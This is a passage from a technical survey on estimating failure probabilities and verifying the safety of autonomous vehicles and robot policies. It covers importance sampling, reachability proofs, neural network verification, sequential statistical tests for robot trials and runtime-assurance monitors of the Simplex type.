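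At that rate, direct sampling would collect 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need 33 million miles, so the method would be much more useful for a safer system. The human stand-in may be a weak point. The proposal leaves traffic unchanged where a person would be in no danger, so failures specific to the software appear there only at their natural rate. The test also gave Autoware the true positions of all road users, so the estimate excludes perception errors.

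### Changing the disturbance model

O'Kelly and colleagues point out that a failure probability means something only if testers can estimate the disturbance model. A small change to that model can matter far more than sampling error. In the one-sided sensor example, the estimate had a relative error of 7%, but the answer depends on the assumed noise as follows:

| Distribution of the sensor error | Probability of an error above 4 | Compared with the first row |
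|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.0032% | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | 0.014% | 4.4 times |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1 | 0.18% | 56 times |

The third distribution has the same standard deviation as the first but produces extreme errors more often. The two differ most in the tails, where a team has the fewest measurements.

With importance sampling, the tester can reuse the same runs for a new disturbance model p′ by replacing each weight with p′(x)/q(x), so the second row needs no further simulation. The third row needs new runs because its extreme errors are far larger than those in most of the original runs, so a few enormous weights would dominate the result. A change that makes disturbances depend on each other, such as a truck that blocks both readings, may also need new runs.

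### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The choice depends on how rare failures are, how many random inputs there are and what the simulator reveals:

| Method | Where it works best | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Failures common enough to find about 100, any number of disturbances | Complete runs, pass or fail |
| Surrogate | One or two inputs, expensive runs | Pass or fail, and the probability of each input |
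| Cross-entropy | Rare failures, few inputs, one main failure region | A graded score and the probability of each sequence |
| Splitting | Rare failures, many disturbances | A graded score and a way to vary a sequence slightly |
| State-dependent proposal | Rare failures, long runs | A graded score, the state at each step and the probability of each disturbance |

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) warns that realistic test pipelines rarely provide the explicit probabilities that importance sampling needs. A sensible procedure is therefore:

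1. Start with direct sampling. If the budget allows about 100 failures, use nothing else, because there is no proposal to get wrong.
2. Otherwise, pick the method in the table that fits the inputs and the simulator.
3. Take the failures from earlier searches, including any from diffusion sampling, and check that the proposal or surrogate covers each kind.
4. Make the problem easier, for example by increasing the noise until direct sampling finds about 100 failures, and check that both methods agree there.
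5. Repeat the estimate from different starting points. Large disagreements reveal a problem, although agreement does not rule out a region that every attempt missed.

Standard confidence intervals for importance sampling assume enough runs for the average to be approximately normally distributed, but a few large weights can make this assumption false. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs.

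A useful report gives the estimate, its interval, the disturbance model, and how the estimate changes under other disturbance models. For the look-twice plan, it might read: "The car hits a pedestrian in 0.40% of simulated approaches (95% interval 0.39% to 0.41%, one million direct runs). This assumes a pedestrian in 10% of approaches, a detection rate of 0.8 and independent readings. The collision rate is 0.1% if the detection rate is 0.9, 0.9% if it is 0.7, and 2% if the truck blocks both readings."

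## Proving that a policy cannot fail, or bounding how often it does

Even a million simulated runs leave most possible sequences of disturbances untried. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that a proof covers every sequence, but only under a set of assumptions.

A proof covers only what is in the model, so its guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. If it assumes that a car's brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the car when ice reduces braking below that level. A test on an icy road would include the effect of the ice even if the engineers had not thought of it.

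To prove that a failure is impossible, engineers also have to put a limit on each disturbance, and many disturbances have no natural limit. If they cut off normally distributed sensor noise at four standard deviations, about 6 readings in 100,000 will fall outside the limit, or one every 26 minutes at ten readings a second. The proof does not cover runs that contain such a reading.

### Reachable sets

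The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states, under given bounds on the disturbances. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system cannot fail within the model.

Suppose a car brakes for a line across the road. Its speed v is between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, the brakes respond after 0.5 seconds, and they then slow the car at a constant rate a of between 5 and 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

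d = 0.5v + v² / (2a)

This distance grows with speed and shrinks with stronger braking, so two calculations cover every combination:

shortest: 0.5 × 9.5 + 9.5² / 12 = 12.3 metres

longest: 0.5 × 10.5 + 10.5² / 10 = 16.3 metres

If the line is 17 metres away, the car always stops before it. But on a wet road where braking may drop to 4.5 m/s², the longest stopping distance is 17.5 metres, so the car can cross the line and the proof correctly fails.

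### Why a proof can fail for a safe system

Most reachable sets have no simple formula, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set avoids every unsafe state, so does the true set. If the larger set includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) stress in *Closing the Loop* that this does not mean the system is unsafe.

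Over-approximation often comes from ignoring how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a tool computes the braking distance as vt − ½at², where t is the time from the start of braking to a standstill. It correctly finds that t is between 1.58 and 2.1 seconds, but then treats v, a and t as independent, so it uses the longest time in vt and the shortest in ½at². Adding the distance travelled during the delay gives a bound of 21.0 metres. The tool therefore cannot prove that the car stops within 17 metres, although the car never needs more than 16.3.

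The usual remedy is to split the problem. If the tool divides the speeds and the braking rates into ten ranges each and checks all 100 combinations separately, the worst bound falls to 16.9 metres and the proof succeeds. But a system with twelve uncertain quantities would need a trillion combinations, so practical tools split only where it helps most, a strategy called branch and bound.

Over-approximation also accumulates over time. Suppose a car weaves about the centre of its lane so that, in suitable units, its sideways position and speed trace a circle when plotted against each other. Both start within 0.1 of zero, and after every eighth of a circle the tool encloses the possible values in an upright box. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide, and the next step starts from that wider box. After one full circle, the box is 16 times its original width and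 includes positions 1.6 metres off centre, although the real car never strays more than about 0.14 metres. If the edge of the lane is 0.9 metres from the centre, the proof fails even though the car always stays in its lane.

### Computing a failure probability exactly

The look-twice plan at the crosswalk sometimes fails, so we can only prove how often. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute that frequency from the model, without sampling. They work on a Markov chain, which has states and fixed transition probabilities but no choices. The user writes the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, Vázquez and colleagues used PRISM to check their ship's limit on near collisions.

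A POMDP leaves the choice of action open, but a fixed policy with finite memory removes that choice. Each state of the resulting chain is a pair, made up of the true state and the contents of the policy's memory. The memory determines the action, the transition function gives the probabilities of the next state, and the observation function gives the probabilities of what the system sees and therefore remembers. The probability h(s) of eventually failing from chain state s then satisfies

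h(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 for any state from which no failure can follow.

In the crosswalk example, the checker can work backwards from the second reading. If a pedestrian is present and the first reading was silent, the car fails if the second is silent too, so the failure probability h is 0.2. If a pedestrian is present and no readings have been taken, h = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A pedestrian is present in one approach in ten, so at the start h = 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, or exactly 0.4%, with no sampling error.

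The equations also handle runs of unlimited length. In the two-door problem, an agent that waits for a lead of two sounds on one side could in principle listen forever, so no list of runs is complete. But its memory is a small counter, and solving for h gives

0.15² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.030

so it opens the tiger's door 3% of the time.

A checker can also leave a number in the model as a symbol. If the detection rate is d, the look-twice plan has a collision rate of 0.1 × (1 − d)². To meet a limit of 0.1%, the sensor must detect at least 90% of pedestrians, which gives its designers a target.

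Checking a given policy is far easier than finding the best one, which is PSPACE-complete or worse. It requires only solving a set of linear equations for the Markov chain that the policy produces. That chain can still become very large, because its size is the number of true states multiplied by the number of memory states.

A policy that acts on beliefs may not have finite memory, since every new observation can produce a belief that has not occurred before. The checker then has to approximate, for instance by following the beliefs for a fixed number of steps. Counting all unfinished runs as safe gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and counting them all as failures gives an upper bound.

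These results are exact only for the model. Vázquez and colleagues took their transition probabilities from simulation data, so any error in that data carries over into the computed probability.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
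3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every state s′ that can follow under the allowed disturbances.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the braking car, let g be the distance left to the line once the brakes take hold. A suitable function is

B = v² / 10 − g

The car covers at most 5.25 metres during the delay, so g is at least 11.75 metres when braking begins. The speed is at most 10.5 m/s, so B is at most −0.725. Beyond the line g is negative, so B is positive. During braking, B changes at the rate v(1 − a/5), which is never positive if the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more.

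The proof holds for any length of time, and no error accumulates from step to step. The difficulty is finding B. Some researchers train a neural network to serve as B and then have to prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere.

### Verifying neural networks

According to Katz and colleagues, the networks that engineers trained to compress the ACAS X tables for aircraft collision avoidance were among the first applications of neural network verification. A typical query is whether the network always advises a climb when the other aircraft is below and both are in level flight.

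Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, answered such queries for 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it is either off or passes z on unchanged. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear and easy to check. There are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns for 300 neurons, but Reluplex examined far fewer because it left each neuron undecided for as long as possible. The problem remains NP-complete in the worst case, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

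Most leading tools now calculate bounds for each neuron, pass them through the network and split cases where the bounds are too loose. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on their sum is 2. That is too loose to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.5. If the tool treats positive and negative x separately, one neuron is off in each case, so the bound drops to 1 and the proof succeeds.

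Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how far such tools have come. The original solvers needed between seconds and days for each ACAS Xu query, and some queries never finished. In 2025, three tools each settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The table compares this with other tests from the competition:

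| Network | Parameters | What the query covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN, the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with one or more pixels changed | 18 of 18 |
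| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with all pixels changed slightly | 125 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query about a classifier with 138 million parameters, but only five-eighths of those about transformers less than a thousandth as large. The transformer queries were harder partly because their proposers had filtered out easy ones. Each image query covers only tiny changes to one picture, so proving all of them would still leave almost all possible pictures unchecked.

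Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Every query in one competition benchmark had a hidden counterexample, yet the results list 12 and 18 of the 50 queries as "verified" for two of the tools. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke the requirement on one computer but not on another. A team that relies on a proof should therefore repeat it with a second, independent tool and check the network on the hardware that will run it.

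### Networks in a closed loop

A network that passes every such query can still cause a collision, because each advisory changes the situation the network faces next. A closed-loop proof has to cover the network and the vehicle together over many steps, so tools can handle only much smaller systems.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 standard problems with up to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 time steps and controllers of at most a few hundred neurons. In one problem, a car with a 100-neuron cruise controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved in half a second that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. Two earlier tools of a similar kind took 12 and 111 seconds.

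The researchers found by sampling trajectories that four of the 12 requirements were false, so they used those four only to measure how quickly and tightly each tool computes reachable sets. Sampling takes far less work than attempting a proof, so a team should search for failures first and attempt a proof only if it finds none.

CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements. No tool could prove the other two, which concern a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft approaching another spacecraft. The approaching spacecraft has only four state variables and linear dynamics, but its controller has 512 hidden neurons and its starting region is wide.

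CLIPPER encloses each reachable set in an axis-aligned box, so it loses precision when the set rotates, as with the weaving car. On a problem where a vehicle steers to a target, it took 79 seconds, compared with 13 for CORA, which uses shapes that can rotate with the set. Splitting the set partway through a run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of pieces.

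These proofs apply to a model that moves in fixed time steps, usually 0.05 to 1 second, so they do not cover what happens between steps. Sasaki and colleagues describe continuous-time problems, which avoid this gap. One of them, VerticalCAS, is a simplified version of ACAS X with nine networks of 100 hidden neurons each. It assumes the other aircraft flies straight and level.

### Proofs about ACAS X advisories

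The full ACAS X table has too many cases to check one by one. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the table has about 29 million regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead prove when each kind of advisory is safe to follow. They model the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and check the proof by computer. They can then compare the table's advisories with the situations in which each is proved safe.

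A small calculation shows what a safe region looks like. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The ACAS X specification assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. Reaching 25 feet per second takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Gaining the other 61 feet needed for 100 feet of separation takes 2.4 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, that means about 8,900 feet apart.

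Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues made this comparison in 2015 for the version of ACAS X then in development. They found situations in which the advisory conflicted with their theorem, so a pilot could follow it and still come too close to the other aircraft. Engineers have to examine each counterexample, because in some situations it is already too late for any advisory to help.

Those proofs assumed that the other aircraft keeps flying in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft manoeuvre independently. They identified safe regions from which the aircraft with ACAS X provably always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near mid-air collision, whatever the other aircraft does within set limits. The limits are needed because no strategy can guarantee an escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. The theorem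 guarantees only that a suitable manoeuvre exists, so the pilot still has to choose it.

### A camera in the loop

All these proofs start from known quantities such as distance and speed. A car that steers by camera starts from an image, and nobody has a mathematical description of all the images that a real street can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that it is hard even to state a requirement such as "all images with a car 5 metres ahead". The image also depends on the weather, the look of the car and everything else in view. Geometric camera models can describe simple scenes precisely, but not complex ones.

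Cai and colleagues replace the camera with an image generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures. Its inputs are the true state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a few extra numbers that stand for everything else. The generator and the controller together form one network that takes these numbers as input, so existing tools can analyse it. To limit over-approximation, they chain several time steps into one network instead of rounding the reachable set up to whole grid cells after every step. For an aircraft on a taxiway, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

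Their harder test was an emergency braking system for a car that only has to brake in a straight line, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s divided into 10,000 cells. The earlier method could not prove any cell safe. For one version of the system, the new method left 3,868 cells undecided, with neither a proof of safety nor a simulated failure. Akinwande and colleagues later settled 1,116 of these, some by simple physics without analysing the network. The other 2,752, more than a quarter of all the cells, remain undecided.

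Even a complete proof would apply only to pictures the generator can produce. In the braking system, four extra numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01, represent everything in the scene except the distance. If the generator's training pictures included no low sun or dirty lens, the proof probably does not cover those conditions.

Another approach is to assume a limit on the perception error, prove safety within that limit and test the limit separately. Suppose the braking car starts to react when its camera puts the line 17 metres away, and the camera is wrong by at most 0.5 metres. The line is then at least 16.5 metres away, which is enough for a stop in 16.3. With an error of up to 1 metre, the line could be only 16 metres away, and the proof fails. The tests then only need to estimate how often the error exceeds 0.5 metres. If it never does in 3,000 independent approaches under realistic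 conditions, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 0.1%. If the other assumptions hold, the same bound applies to how often the car crosses the line.

This division of labour is attractive because perception errors are much easier to collect than accidents. It works less well at the crosswalk, where the danger is that the sensor misses a pedestrian completely, an error that no limit in metres can describe. The model needs a detection probability instead. It also has to include the truck that can block both readings, or the checker's exact 0.4% will be as wrong as the simulated figure.

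## Testing learned policies that carry no explicit belief

A tester who can read a car's belief can find a fault before it causes a collision. After two silent readings at the crosswalk, the look-twice car puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.0049, but if the truck blocks both readings, the true probability is 0.023. In 500 approaches with two silent readings, the tester would then find about 11 pedestrians behind the truck instead of the expected two or three, which is enough to show that the sensor model is wrong.

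Many current systems produce no such number. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. General-purpose language models now control robots too. In November 2026 they held the top two places in a company's index of robot policies, ahead of every dedicated robot system, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

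A learned policy of this kind has no explicit belief that a tester can check for calibration. It also has no stated transition model, so the tester cannot look up the probability it assigns to a pedestrian stepping out rather than waiting. Verification tools can analyse a network's weights, but only for narrow queries. Retraining can change every weight, so a correction for one junction may alter the car's behaviour at any other.

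The system still has to keep track of what it can't see, and it often does so with a record of past events. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had its history, but in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same placement. Four layouts are very few, but the tester should treat the memory as part of the system under test, along with the control software. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

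### Scoring beliefs, forecasts and actions separately

One replacement for the missing belief is to ask for it. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, treats an AI agent as if it were solving a POMDP and checks each stage of its decision separately:

| Layer | What the tester checks | At the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies | How likely is a pedestrian? |
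| Forecast | Whether predictions match later outcomes | What happens if the car drives on? |
| Action | Whether decisions do better than a benchmark policy | Does the car stop, go or look again? |
| Utility | Whether the objective is the one people want | Is a collision really 100 times as bad as a stop? |

Dixon uses two standard scores for beliefs, both lower for better predictions. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The logarithmic score averages −ln q, where q is the probability the system gave to what happened. The choice of score matters for rare dangers. If the crosswalk car assigns a probability of 0.0049 when the true probability is 0.023, its expected Brier score is only 1.4% worse than that of a correct belief, while its logarithmic score is 16% worse. A tester who used the Brier score alone could easily overlook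 the error.

Dixon's only experiment is in investment rather than robotics. Each month, a language model received market data and its own previous belief, and gave probabilities for five hidden states of the economy. Other software turned these probabilities into forecasts and then into a portfolio. The model gave "crisis" an average probability of 0.550, although only 0.333 of the months counted as crises. It gave "AI boom" an average of 0.074, although the observed share was 0.278. Yet of the six strategies compared, the portfolio had the best return for its volatility and the smallest peak-to-trough loss. Splitting the money equally earned more, at 23% a year against 16%, but was more volatile.

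So a badly calibrated belief led to a good result, probably because excessive pessimism made the agent cautious. Similarly, a car at the crosswalk that puts the chance of a pedestrian at 0.3 when it is 0.1 will stop every time. It never hits anyone, so counting collisions can't reveal the mistake, even though it raises the car's average cost from 7.71 to 10.

The experiment shows how to carry out the checks but is weak evidence about the agent, because it covers 18 monthly decisions and Dixon had to infer the "true" states from the returns that followed. With so few months, the gap for "crisis" could be due to chance, though the gap for "AI boom" is probably too large.

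The belief a policy reports when asked may also have little to do with its action. In Dixon's agent, the belief feeds the forecasts by design, and removing it lowered the ratio of return to volatility from 1.68 to 1.60. But an end-to-end network can output one probability and base its action on something else. The tester should therefore change the evidence, for example by moving the truck, and check that the reported belief and the action change together.

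Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Researchers have so far concentrated on the simpler question of whether a robot using such a model can predict its own success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found these models miscalibrated and proposed two corrections. One combines the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and the other rescales its confidence to fit past results. *VLAConf* (2026) first scores how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn that score into a probability. A well-calibrated 70% chance of success is useful, but a tester can't tell from it whether the robot has misjudged the position of a cup or the strength of its grip.

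Designers can also build a network that exposes part of its reasoning. The driving model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) can be trained end to end but also outputs objects and road features, which testers can compare with the real scene.

### Comparing two policies with few trials

When inspecting a policy's internals reveals little, researchers have to judge it by outcomes, which take a lot of work to collect on real robots. Someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, so researchers usually run between 10 and 60 trials per policy. Results often arrive one at a time, and researchers may be tempted to stop as soon as the new policy is ahead.

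Suppose a team compares two equally good policies by running a standard 5% significance test after each batch of trials and stopping at the first significant result. Each test adds to the risk of a false winner, which becomes certain if testing can continue indefinitely. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, a medical statistics paper, puts the risk at 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty.

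Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that allows a look after every trial. It works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, fix the acceptable risk of a false winner and the maximum number of trials.
2. Divide that risk among the trials. With a risk of 5% and at most 50 trials per policy, each trial gets 0.1%.
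3. Compute in advance which pairs of success counts justify a decision after each trial, so that the accumulated risk never exceeds its budget.
4. Run both policies once, look up the counts, and either declare a winner or continue.
5. If the maximum arrives without a decision, report that the test couldn't separate the policies.

In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel with two versions of the same policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. With the maximum set at 50, STEP would have needed only 19 trials of each to detect the difference. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. When two published robot models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, the test was inconclusive, which doesn't show that the policies are equal. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference of that size would require setting the maximum at about 500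 trials.

STEP handles only success or failure. The later method in *Beyond Binary Success* also accepts partial credit, and its central calculation is simple. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ (r_new − r_old)

where each r is a score from 0 to 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. For a 5% risk, the tester declares the new policy better if X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, for example, a success for the new policy alone multiplies X by 1.5, a success for the old one alone halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

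Testers can check X after every trial without invalidating the test because X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

Ranking many policies makes false winners more likely because each comparison between two policies is another chance of error, and ten policies form 45 pairs. A simple correction allows each pair a 45th of the total allowed risk of error, so every comparison takes longer. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the risk budget of each settled pair to the undecided pairs. It also uses simulations to choose which pairs start with more of the budget. If the simulator is poor, whether or not it is a learned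 world model, it can waste trials but can't invalidate the ranking.

### What 61 successes in 100 mean

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a copy of those files. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

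A simple binomial interval for 61 successes in 100 runs is about 51% to 71%, but the tasks differ so much that this range describes almost none of them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor task. Every model completed all the walking episodes, and none finished loading the laundry. The other five tasks account for GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining 21 successes, out of 50 episodes.

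| What the tester wants to know | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the toy piano | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Success at loading laundry | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Average over household tasks in general | 61% over ten tasks | At least as wide as 35% to 87% |

Even the range in the last row is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the ten tasks were a random sample of household work, which they aren't. The 61% is not useful to a buyer who wants a robot for the laundry.

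The ten episodes of a task also depend on each other, because they all start from the same notes. If a model writes down a bad way to grip a dish, it could repeat the mistake in all ten episodes. To measure that effect, testers would have to repeat the practice phase as well as the scored episodes.

### Outside the training conditions

Snyder and colleagues also measured how much a learned policy's success rate can drop when the scene changes slightly. A robot cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the kind of towel and mug it had seen in training. On the same task with a checkered towel and a taller mug, the policy succeeded in 28%.

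Smaller changes are harder to measure. One model's success rate at placing the carrot fell from 68% to 59% when the probability of distracting objects on the counter rose from 20% to 40%, but 100 trials in each condition were too few to rule out random variation.

General-purpose models have seen far more varied images, but 新智元 reports that all four language models it compared still scored lower when noise or obstructions degraded the camera image. The drop was nearly four times as large for GPT-6.1 Sol as for Claude Opus 5.5, a model of the same generation. In driving, the planner trained among copies of itself likewise crashed far more often in unfamiliar traffic.

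These results show that a tester has to vary even details that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern on a towel, and report each condition separately. They don't establish a typical rate of decline.

### Testing again after every update

Updating a model can change its success rate as much as changing the scene can. On a real two-armed robot tested on 16 tasks with 30 trials each, average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Performance on one task can fall even when the average rises, and a drop from 18 of 30 successes to 12 of 30 could still be due to chance.

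A regression test repeats old tests on the new version to catch damage caused by an update. In ordinary software, the same input should give the same output, so one run per test is often enough. A learned policy may choose a different route each time, so the team has to run each scenario repeatedly and decide how much variation is acceptable. It also has to expect false alarms, because with 200 scenarios, each tested at the 5% level, about ten will appear to have changed even if none has. A sensible approach is to run new trials of the flagged scenarios before concluding that the update caused the change.

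There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents. Only 14 mainly concerned changes over time, such as updates and drift, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, describe a way to test agents whose runs never repeat exactly. Their program merges a few successful runs into a graph and finds the states that every path to the goal passes through. A new run passes if it contains these states in the right order, whatever else happens in between. With three example runs of an agent operating a computer, the program correctly judged all 25 further runs, while the agent's own reports were right 82% of the time. The program was worse at identifying why runs failed, and recognised only one of the three failures that were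 the agent's fault.

A robot would need additional checks because the method allows extra steps. A robot that knocks over a child on its way to the sink still reaches every required state. With only three examples, a harmless step that occurs in 80% of good runs will also appear in all three about half the time, and the program will then wrongly require it.

Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. In Playground's index, nine of the ten best policies in November 2026 were less than three months old. A team that retrains monthly must either restart its count of failure-free hours with each update or argue that the old hours are still evidence about the new version. Regression tests support that argument, but only for the situations they include.

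### The case that learned policies are safer

An explicit belief is easy to check, but it can be wrong in ways that a learned policy avoids. A policy trained on enough real approaches could learn that a second silence behind a truck adds no information, and stop, even though nobody had modelled the truck. Hand-written systems also depend on someone to foresee each situation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and argues that data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant.

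The strongest evidence for this view is practical experience. Waymo says that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver and are making roads safer where they operate. The Axios article gives no crash rates, though, so it can't establish that roads are safer. The mileage also doesn't show that end-to-end networks are safe, because Waymo's system keeps structured outputs and a separate safety check. The company told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in a high standard that newer rivals would struggle to meet, and considers the question open.

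The evidence on robots so far is mostly about ability. Language models have overtaken dedicated policies in Playground's index, but a success rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. A robot that fails to pick up a glass and one that shatters it both score zero, so a safety comparison would have to count the breakages.

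## Guarding the policy in operation

A team that cannot show that a complex policy is safe can put a simpler component, called a runtime monitor, between the policy and the vehicle. The monitor tracks the vehicle and switches control to a fallback when the vehicle comes too close to breaking a safety condition. Although the monitor acts only in operation, engineers have to design, prove and test it beforehand because part of the case for deployment depends on it.

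Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the main attraction is that a safety proof for the monitor and fallback does not get harder as the policy grows more complex. The paper also warns that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the policy but cannot replace it.

Suppose a policy gets into danger in one run in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail in one dangerous run in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in 100,000 runs, but this is valid only if the second rate was measured on dangers that this policy causes. A rate from separate tests can't be used, because situations that defeat the policy are often hard for the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proposed a method that avoids this problem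 when one component is so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. According to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, the system's failure probability is then at most the complex component's failure probability times the probability that the simple one is not perfect. If engineers are 99% sure that the monitor and fallback never fail, they can claim at most one accident in 100,000 runs. They could hardly be that sure if the monitor relies on a noisy sensor.

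### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Its parts are a complex controller (here the policy), a monitor with a switching condition, and a verified backup controller. In a common version, the following happens in every control cycle:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The switching condition tests whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
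4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The backup can be much less capable than the policy. A car's backup might brake in a straight line, and an aircraft's might fly in circles. The backup must still be able to work when it is needed, so it is not enough for the vehicle to be safe at this moment. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

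The switching condition follows from the backup's reachable set. Take the braking car again, whose brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it by at least 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs up to 15 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the policy could accelerate until the next check. With a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would cover another 1.0 metre and reach 10.3 m/s, so the monitor has to switch when the distance to the line falls below

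1.0 + 0.5 × 10.3 + 10.3² / 10 = 16.8 metres

A monitor that checked once a second would have to switch at 34.9 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the set of recoverable states by the most that the state can change in one time step.

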